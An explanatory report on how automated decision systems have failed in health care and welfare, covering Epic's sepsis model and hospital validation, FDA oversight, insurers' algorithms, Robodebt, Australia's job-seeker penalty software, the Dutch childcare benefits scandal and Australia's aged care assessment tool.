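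Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, switched on the original sepsis model in December 2022, eighteen months after the Michigan results appeared. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits that began in its two emergency departments the following year. Within the six-hour window that Epic recommends, the alert had a sensitivity of 14.7 percent, and 7.6 percent of alerts were correct. Over the whole hospital stay, sensitivity rose to 41 percent and the share of correct alerts to 31 percent, but half of the correct alerts came after the sepsis had started. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black and many were poor, and the researchers thought they probably differed from the patients whose data were used to develop the model.

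Epic released a revised model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it at four health systems that had done this, and it performed better than the original at all four.

| Health system | Area under the curve | Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | Correct alerts at that cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
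| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The cut-offs matter most to a hospital planning to use the model. If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's cut-off of 35, it would have missed many of the cases that a cut-off of 14 catches. False alarms also remain common, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the original model's alerts in 2023.

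By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

It is less clear whether either version saves lives. Epic has cited a 22 percent fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health in South Carolina and a 7 percent fall at Yale after they introduced the original. The four-site test of the revised model did not measure deaths. The same commentary cites TREWS, a sepsis tool that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, which reduced deaths in a trial at several hospitals. That result makes it hard to blame the original model's record only on hospitals that failed to test it. The model was also poorly designed, and hospitals would have learned this by testing it.

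### What a local test takes

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, tested Epic's revised model before deciding whether to use it. Staff first matched each of the model's inputs to the right field in their own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 past encounters. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient, but clinicians did not see the scores. The team compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters and read 35 patient records to confirm that their database queries found the right cases. They also checked whether the model's performance declined from week to week or differed between groups of patients.

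They also had to decide what counted as sepsis. The definition most common in research covered 5,832 encounters, while the one the US government uses to rate hospitals covered 2,366. The model's area under the curve was 0.89 with the first definition and 0.94 with the second, so a vendor and a hospital can correctly report different results for the same model. The result also depended on the ward. When predicting sepsis within eight hours, the model scored 0.90 in emergency departments and 0.76 in intensive care.

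Testing a model takes months of work by emergency doctors, infection specialists and data analysts, which few hospitals can spare. Small hospitals also have too few cases, a problem that money alone would not solve. The two smallest hospitals in the Massachusetts study had 102 sepsis cases between them in more than five months. With about 50 cases, a hospital that measured a sensitivity of 60 percent could be confident only that the true figure was between 46 and 74 percent. It would need years of data to get a precise answer, and by then the model or the patients might have changed.

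### How many hospitals test

The best national evidence comes from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues analysed the 2023 wave and found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models built into their record systems. MedTech Dive reported that 61 percent of those hospitals had tested models for accuracy on their own data. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) highlights that 44 percent had tested for bias.

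The following year's figures were better. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a government brief, reports that 71 percent of hospitals used such models in 2024. Of these hospitals, 71 percent had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, 57 percent had tested all or most for bias, and 58 percent monitored all or most after launch. If hospitals that checked only a few models are included, the figures are 82 percent for accuracy, 74 percent for bias and 79 percent for monitoring.

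These numbers probably overstate how well hospitals test their models. About half of the hospitals invited replied, and they were describing their own work. The survey had no question about how good the tests were. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, explain that a test could use data from the hospital "or health system", so a hospital may count one that its parent organisation did mostly on patients elsewhere. The spread across nine hospitals in a single network suggests that such a test is not a safe substitute for one on the hospital's own patients. On bias testing, 21 percent of hospitals using these models answered "don't know", even though the person answering is typically the chief information officer, who ought to know.

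Hospitals with more resources are more likely to use prediction models and to test them. In 2024, 86 percent of hospitals in a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37 percent of independent ones. Chang and colleagues also found that larger, urban and system-owned hospitals were more likely to test for accuracy and bias. A small rural hospital is therefore less likely to have a faulty model, but also less likely to discover the fault if it does.

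Generative AI is now weakening that accidental protection. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 wave, which covered 2,203 hospitals. It found that 77 percent used generative AI, more than double the 2024 figure, and 69 percent used predictive AI, whether or not it was part of the health record. Other things equal, hospitals that belonged to a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, but only 16 points more likely to use generative AI. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, lagged significantly in predictive AI but not in generative AI.

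The most common generative tool, used by 73 percent of hospitals, records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. It raises no alerts, so measures such as sensitivity and alert burden don't suit it. To test it, a hospital would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings and count the details that are missing or made up. Richwine and colleagues measured adoption, not testing, so the 2024 figures are still the latest on how many hospitals check their models, and they cover only predictive models.

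### What the Food and Drug Administration reviews

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. A company must usually show that the software is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, before selling it. By mid-2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, mostly for reading medical images.

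Much hospital software is outside the remit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Models for billing and scheduling are not medical devices. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress also exempted some software that gives clinicians recommendations, if they can review the reasons themselves and do not have to rely mainly on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and treated urgent warnings, including sepsis alerts, as devices. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to some decision-support software, such as software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

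Hospitals' use of Epic's sepsis model shows how far practice can be from the guidance. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency* notes that the FDA first cleared an AI sepsis tool in 2024, and that the tool came from a company other than Epic. By then hospitals had been using Epic's model for about six years. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that the cleared tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, had an area under the curve of 0.81 on outside patients. Epic had reported a similar figure for its own model, but a regulator had examined the evidence for the ImmunoScore.

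FDA authorisation does not replace local validation. The agency reviews the developer's evidence, which usually comes from a limited number of sites, and does not test the product in each hospital that buys it. After launch, the agency relies heavily on reports of harm. These reports are a poor way to detect missed alerts, because a sepsis case without an alert looks like an ordinary late diagnosis.

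The FDA has also lost staff. Early in 2025 the government dismissed recently hired employees across the agency, including some who reviewed AI devices, and then asked some of them to return. In March it announced a cut of about 3,500 FDA jobs, saying that device reviewers would be exempt. That exemption protects formal reviews better than related work, such as writing guidance and monitoring products after approval.

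Hospitals could do more of the checking themselves if vendors told them more about their models. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required companies with certified health record software to disclose how they trained and tested the predictive models they supply. In December 2025, the health department proposed dropping the requirement. That would save vendors some paperwork, but it would make models harder to check for hospitals that cannot run a study like the one in Massachusetts.

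### Sharing the work

Most hospitals cannot repeat that study for every model, so some researchers want to pool the testing. In 2023 Nigam Shah, John Halamka and colleagues proposed a national network of assurance laboratories, which would test models on data from several health systems and report how they perform for different groups of patients. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, took up the idea. Republican members of Congress objected that large companies could be judging their competitors' products, and small developers worried about the cost.

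The sepsis evidence also suggests that a laboratory could not have set the right cut-off for each hospital. The four cut-offs in the 2026 study average about 29, which is right for Oregon but twice what Michigan needed. A laboratory could have shown in 2018, though, that the original model was weak at nearly every site, so that hundreds of hospitals did not have to find this out separately. Laboratories would be most useful for rejecting bad models, and hospitals would still have to adjust the ones that passed.

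The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance with the coalition in September 2025. It advises hospitals to make someone responsible for AI, check models for bias, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. Because the guidance is voluntary, a hospital can ignore it and keep its accreditation. Making it compulsory would change that, but a rural hospital with no data analyst would then have to document tests it cannot do. Richwine and colleagues suggest that a federal programme for rural health could pay for some of the capacity such hospitals lack.

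### Insurers' algorithms

Health insurers use algorithms to help decide which care to pay for, and outsiders can see even less of these. One tool, nH Predict, estimates how long an older patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that the insurer UnitedHealth used it to cut off payments while patients still needed care. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not decide coverage. In 2024 a US Senate subcommittee reported that the company's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, as it automated more of the process. The timing suggests a link but does not prove that an algorithm caused the refusals.

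Federal regulators could not answer the question from the data they routinely collected. Private plans in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, reported how many requests they refused and how many appeals they lost. They did not have to report which type of care they had refused, why, or whether an algorithm was involved. Under Medicare's rules, a plan must consider the individual patient and cannot rely on an algorithm alone, but checking this requires reading case files.

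Appeals do not fill this gap, because most refusals are never challenged. The health research organisation KFF found that these plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 percent of the refusals and won, at least in part, 81.7 percent of the time. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all refusals that were wrong is probably lower than four-fifths. But about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If one in ten of those was wrong, that would be 280,000 wrong refusals, nearly as many as the roughly 306,000 that were at least partly overturned on appeal.

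## How Robodebt multiplied decisions and removed the checks

A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses care has to appeal. Australia's Robodebt scheme went further and made welfare recipients disprove debts that no official had checked. It started with pilots in 2015. The government stopped raising debts this way in November 2019 and promised refunds in 2020. The software followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

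A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, published its report on Robodebt in July 2023. The report's overview calls the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

### From a tax record to a debt

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, so people get help in the fortnights when they earn little or nothing. Recipients declare their earnings to Centrelink, the payment service run by the Department of Human Services (now Services Australia). Robodebt compared old declarations with tax records.

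1. The department obtained from the tax office the income that each recipient's employers had reported for a financial year.
2. Software compared that income with what the recipient had declared.
3. If the two differed, the department sent the person a letter with instructions to go online and explain.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software applied income averaging. It spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given.
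5. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in a fortnight, the software treated the difference as an overpayment. The department raised a debt and could add a 10 percent penalty.
6. The department deducted the money from current benefits or demanded repayments. It could also seize tax refunds and send debt collectors after people who did not respond.

Before Robodebt, the department already compared tax and benefit records and used the results to pick about 20,000 files a year with large differences and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details of the payments. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these steps.

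Robodebt moved the burden of proof to the recipient, who might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. The department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online. Many former recipients had moved house or stopped checking their government accounts, so they never saw a letter.

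The department had reason to expect this, because only about 40 percent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017 the online system had produced debts based on averaging for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had dealt with. Some had logged in and confirmed a correct yearly total, with no warning that the software would average it.

### How averaging invents income

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a financial year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the second half. Under the rules of this invented benefit, she can earn $150 a fortnight before her payment falls, and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. She declares her income correctly throughout. Her employer reports $26,000 for the whole year, and the software divides this by 26 fortnights.

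| Per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | $175 |
| False overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false overpayments add up to $5,525. With the 10 percent penalty, the department would demand $6,077.50 from someone who owes nothing. Averaging also understates her earnings in the first half of the year, but this does not help her, because she claimed no benefit then.

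Averaging sometimes gives the right answer. Under the same rules, someone who was on the benefit all year and earned $400 and $800 in alternate fortnights would lose $450 every four weeks with or without averaging. The errors arise when people move in and out of work, which is when they are most likely to need income support.

### The caseload

In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release, whose last part involved about 1,000 people, to sending 20,000 notices a week. According to the commission's report, its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace and 43 weeks at the new one.

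The table estimates how many officers would have been needed to keep checking every case. The weekly load is the number of cases needing review multiplied by the hours each one takes. The backlog grows by that load minus the hours staff have available. The table uses a 35-hour week and assumes two hours per file for illustration.

| | Files a week | Hours of work a week | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
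| 20,000 files a year | 385 | 769 | 22 |
| 20,000 notices a week | 20,000 | 40,000 | 1,143 |

If the department had kept a team of 22, each week of notices would have added 51 weeks of work to its backlog. If each review took longer, both staffing figures would rise, but the second would still be 52 times the first. Reviewing only the cases of people who did not reply would have reduced the load, but if 60 percent failed to reply, as in the pilots, the department would still have had 12,000 files to review each week, enough work for 686 officers.

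The government did not intend to hire more officers to handle the extra cases. It expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and most of those savings depended on keeping officers out of most cases. The extra cases were also less promising than the old ones. The commission thought that the 20,000 or so files already reviewed for each past year had probably yielded most of the money.

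Some of the work returned to people because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many contract and agency staff to deal with enquiries. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that these workers lacked the necessary expertise. They also mostly dealt with problems after the letters had gone out, although earlier checks could have prevented many of those problems.

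### Faulty software, ignored warnings and legal advice

The department rushed the launch of the online system without properly evaluating the pilots. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. It could also count the same job twice if the employer's name appeared differently in the two sets of records. The department had not tested the screens on recipients before the launch, having scheduled those tests for 2017. Even compliance officers struggled to use the system. Better engineering could have fixed these faults, but it would have left averaging in place.

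The commission also recommended that Services Australia consult front-line staff when designing programmes and give them an open way to send feedback to managers. The government that received the report said ministers had dismissed or ignored concerns from public servants, victims, community groups and lawyers, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. That government belonged to a rival party and had reason to blame its predecessor, but the commission also found that the problems were plain by early 2017. Newspapers had reported on demonstrably false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the minister explaining the averaging error. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media.

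In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 a briefing to ministers said that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that officials should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March the draft proposal for cabinet said that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that officials would assess income in the same way as before.

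In 2017 another in-house lawyer advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", without citing any statute or case. The law firm Clayton Utz disagreed in a draft advice in August 2018, but officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. Tribunal members were already setting aside individual debts for the same reason, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal agencies, had investigated the scheme without publicly questioning its legality. The government gave way only after two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, then advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

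More staff alone would not have made the scheme lawful. In a manual version that the department ran in 2015, officers handled the cases but still used the employer's figure to raise a debt if the recipient did not respond, so those debts were unlawful too. Extra officers would have helped only if they had gone back to asking employers what they had paid and when, the slow work that Robodebt was supposed to replace.

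### Refunds and compensation

*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate inquiry report, estimates that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million, often through private debt collectors. Some families received debt notices at Christmas. Some people went without food, and others died by suicide.

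In 2020 the government announced that it would refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. According to the commission, this meant repaying $746 million to about 381,000 people and writing off $1.751 billion in debts. The refunds returned money that people had not owed, but did not compensate them for what they had gone through.

The department twice chased Katherine Prygodicz for a debt of more than $14,000. She launched a class action, which the government settled for $112 million in November 2020. Lawyers later challenged that settlement because it had not taken into account what the royal commission uncovered. On 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million of this, an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever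 class action settlement approved* (2026).

SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the written-off debts and the two settlements, so most of it is probably money the government had no right to collect. Even so, the scheme was supposed to bring in money and instead left the government with a large compensation bill.

In September 2026 Parliament passed a bill that protects the settlement payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The payments will not be taxable or reduce anyone's benefits, and claimants should receive them before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The company that financed the class action has gone to an appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

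### Two recommendations on automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains two recommendations on automated decisions in general. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Under the same recommendation, people should have a clear way to seek review of a decision, departments should explain in plain language where they use automation, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults and for fairness, bias and ease of use.

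In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some of them only in principle, according to Services Australia. The two recommendations on a legal framework and an auditing body ask the government only to "consider" acting, so accepting them committed it to very little. It has enacted neither the framework nor the body.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

A smaller failure in the same welfare system shows why an outside auditor might be useful. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who miss compulsory tasks, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. They get demerit points for missed tasks, and five points can put them in the "penalty zone". In that zone, they lose one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second. The third ends the payment, and they have to wait four weeks and apply again. A large computer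 system with fixed rules runs most of this process.

Until April 2022 the law said that an official "must" cut or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so the official also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. A penalty might be inappropriate if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. But the software did not change, and it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse for a third failure.

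The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Robodebt harmed far more people, but losing an entire payment can be catastrophic for someone living below the poverty line.

The employment department, which was responsible for the policy, had asked for the change in wording. But its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would mean. Services Australia, which paid the benefits, noticed that "must" was gone and said it was "critically important" to discuss this. It dropped the matter after the employment department told it that existing processes would stay the same.

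Later checks missed the error because they did not compare the software with the law. The employment department tested updates against its business rules, which described how the system should behave, but it had not revised those rules to match the new law. Software could therefore pass the test and still break the law. Services Australia's quality checks were supposed to find decisions without a legal basis, but the agency assumed that the automatic cancellations had one.

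Outside lawyers spotted the problem in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department received a draft legal opinion in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July, almost ten months after the first warning. It first told the Commonwealth Ombudsman in November 2024. An auditor with the powers described in recommendation 17.2 could have compared the software with the statute without waiting for the department to report the mistake.

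The system had other faults. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte found that it had become increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law or the policy. Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The Point's *Employment services system faces major reform after years of criticism and failure* (2026) reports that a second report by the Ombudsman, in December 2025, found high rates of overturned decisions and poor oversight of the private companies that supervise job seekers.

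The 2022 law also required the head of the employment department to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and accessibility. The department was still drafting it when the royal commission reported. The department then postponed the framework to fit it into the government-wide approach that the commission had recommended to prevent another Robodebt. It consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is now considering the responses.

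It has nevertheless restarted some penalties. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026. One suspends payments to people who refuse work. The other cancels a suspended payment if the person does not complete a step needed to restore it, called a "reconnection requirement", within four weeks. The cancellations that the Ombudsman found unlawful in 2025 are still on hold. In August, Simon Duggan said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that he expected them to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with people involved in key parts of the decision. The department is also inviting people who lost payments unlawfully to claim compensation.

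The resumed cancellations could affect many more people than the paused ones. The Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) says that the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments in one year under the rules it was bringing back, and that people routinely wait more than three hours on the phone for help with unfair penalties. The group's *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) adds that cancellations can again happen without human oversight. But Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful tests, software changes and better guidance for decision-makers, which suggests that officials play some part in cancellations.

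A human check on every cancellation would probably be affordable. If an official spent half an hour on each of 80,000 cases a year, the work would take about 22 full-time staff. The half hour is again an assumption, but even two hours per case would take only about 88. Cost is therefore a much weaker excuse for not checking cancellations than it was for Robodebt, where the government could not have hired more than a thousand reviewers and still kept the promised savings.

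### Proposals in 2026

In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework to regulate automated decisions by federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* lists this among five new priorities for AI safety. The commitment comes three years after the commission recommended such rules, and does not yet give anyone a new right.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people override the software in high-risk cases and give those affected a right to a fast review. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) explains that she wanted one standard for the whole government because ministers had been fixing systems one at a time, most recently an aged-care assessment tool. Her announcement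 covers much of recommendation 17.1 but does not mention an auditing body like the one in 17.2. A private member's bill has little chance of becoming law without the government's support.

Another bill would make it easier to automate decisions that call for judgement in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. It would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that involve discretion. The job seekers' cancellations were unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion that Parliament had created. Under the disability bill, a minister could arrange for software to exercise such discretion. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

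## Reviewers without information or the power to override

Robodebt removed the officials who used to read each file. The usual remedy is to put a person back, and many laws on automated decisions now require one. But reviewers will catch few mistakes unless they know why the system produced its result, have time to compare that result with other evidence, and can change it. Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims did not know why the software had selected those claims. Australian aged care assessors know their cases well but cannot change the system's result.

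### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays much of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits office pays the money in advance, based on the parents' own estimates of their income and childcare hours, and corrects the amount after the year ends. Many honest parents therefore have to pay something back. In 2013, news that gangs had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses to collect benefits caused a political outcry, and the government demanded tougher checks.

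That year the benefits office began using a machine-learning risk model to choose which applications its officials should check by hand. The model learned from past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, then gave each new one a risk score. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reports that not having Dutch citizenship raised an applicant's score. The office stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

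An official had to review each flagged application but, according to Amnesty, got no information about why the score was high. An official who knew that citizenship had pushed up a score could have discounted it or complained about it. Without that information, a reviewer who knows only that the computer flagged a file will look for anything wrong with it. A year of childcare invoices often contains some error, such as a missing signature or hours that do not match the contract.

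The repayment rules made such faults ruinous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share lost the whole year's benefit. Suppose the bill is €10,000, of which the state pays €9,000 and the mother should pay €1,000, but she can prove only €900. She has accounted for €9,900, or 99 percent of the bill, so a proportionate rule would take back 1 percent of the benefit, or €90, but the benefits office would demand all €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the office's reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that repayments could be proportionate.

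Many families came under suspicion without the model's involvement. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the benefits of parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, before establishing whether any of them had done anything wrong. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families. According to the parliamentary inquiry report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), officials worked on an "80/20" assumption that four out of five people in a suspect group would be guilty. The office also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable payment plan.

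| Part of the process | Effect on parents | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | Applicants without Dutch citizenship were more likely to face a check | The benefits office's choice of inputs |
| Manual review | Officials searched files without knowing the reason for the score | The benefits office's procedures |
| Group investigations | Whole groups lost their payments before anyone had assessed them individually | The fraud team's policy |
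| All-or-nothing repayment | A small gap in the paperwork became a debt for the whole year | The office's reading of the statute, which the courts upheld |
| Intent or gross negligence label | Parents could not spread their repayments | Collection policy |

The model helps explain who came under suspicion, but not why the debts were so large. A better-informed reviewer might have reduced the discrimination, but would still have had to reclaim €9,000 over a €100 gap because the rules required it. The parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

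Almost 70,000 parents had applied to be recognised as victims by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion. The whole programme costs several times that, because it also pays off debts, compensates for larger losses and supports the children.

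### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia's Support at Home programme pays for services that help older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. Software then places the person in a funding class, and a separate algorithm sets their priority for receiving help. *Aged care single assessment system*, a page by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the classification software as "a rules-based algorithm", so it does not learn from new cases, but its designers did use data to set the rules. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments in a 2023 trial, and Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need.

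Since 1 November 2025 the assessor has been unable to change the resulting class. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, include the guidance sent to staff the day before. Assessors could still use the software's override function to recommend short-term care or a move to a care home, but not to move someone from, say, class 3 to class 4 of home support. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision, but the law requires the delegate to follow the prescribed method, which is the algorithm.

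The ban surprised many of the people it affected. HelloCare (2026) reports that assessors had expected to apply their clinical judgement, and that Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the final system a betrayal of the group's intentions. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided before the 2024–25 budget to remove the override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That was well over a year before the launch, so a last-minute technical problem can't have been the reason.

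At the same hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what the assessors were for. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points out that they do more than Robodebt's officials did, because they still talk to the person. But *The robot decides. The algorithms taking charge of our health* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that about one in four assessments takes place by phone, so the assessor never sees the person's home or how they move around it. Kathy Eagar, an aged care researcher, told the inquiry that only about a fifth of the questionnaire's 622 questions affect the result, so an assessor can record something important that makes no difference to the funding.

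Eagar also gave an example, which Weisenberger reports, of two people whose needs were identical except for a one-point difference in their scores for everyday functioning. One would get about $41,000 and the other about $80,000. Any system of classes will leave somebody just below a cut-off. The assessor who has met both people is well placed to notice when a single point makes that much difference, but has no power to act on it.

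#### Requests for review

People asked for a review of 989 decisions in the tool's first months, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, published by an opposition member of parliament, puts the 989 requests in the first five months, while other accounts count them up to mid-June 2026. The monthly rate was about 14 times the 2024–25 rate on Batt's dates and about nine times on the later ones. Some of the rise may be due to a new programme with new funding classes and a lot of press coverage. The total is also still small for a system that handled more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25.

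The department had finalised 606 requests by early June. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, lists 92 decisions affirmed, 132 varied or set aside, 215 requests withdrawn and 102 without legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. The success rate is 22 percent of all finalised requests, but 59 percent of the 224 in which reviewers either affirmed or changed the decision. Weisenberger reports 834 challenges and says that 13 percent of completed reviews produced a different result. Those figures don't match Liao's and may come from a different date or way of counting.

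The people who ask for a review, like those who appeal against insurers' refusals, are not a random sample, so none of these percentages is an error rate for the tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints about the tool by April. Some people with good grounds to object may never do so. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) argues that a system based on complaints puts too much burden on older people, especially those who are frail or have had bad experiences in institutions.

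#### The Ombudsman's report and the department's defence

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published *Automation and Oversight in Aged Care* on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises its main finding, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find out how answers turned into results. Anderson also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt commission's two recommendations on automated decisions. The report concludes that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent".

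Anderson did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or estimate how often it misclassifies people. The report is therefore strong evidence that nobody can correct an error, but it gives little evidence of how common errors are. Open Forum warns that the tool combines 11 separate clinical instruments, each with its own error rate, and that no study has measured how well the combined assessment predicts the services people later need.

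The department defends the tool mainly as a way to make decisions consistent. It argues that funding is limited and that standard rules should give people with the same needs the same help wherever they live. This is a serious argument, since two assessors can disagree about the same person. But a fixed rule guarantees the same result only for the same answers. Assessors can still record the same needs differently, and the rule ignores needs that the scored questions leave out.

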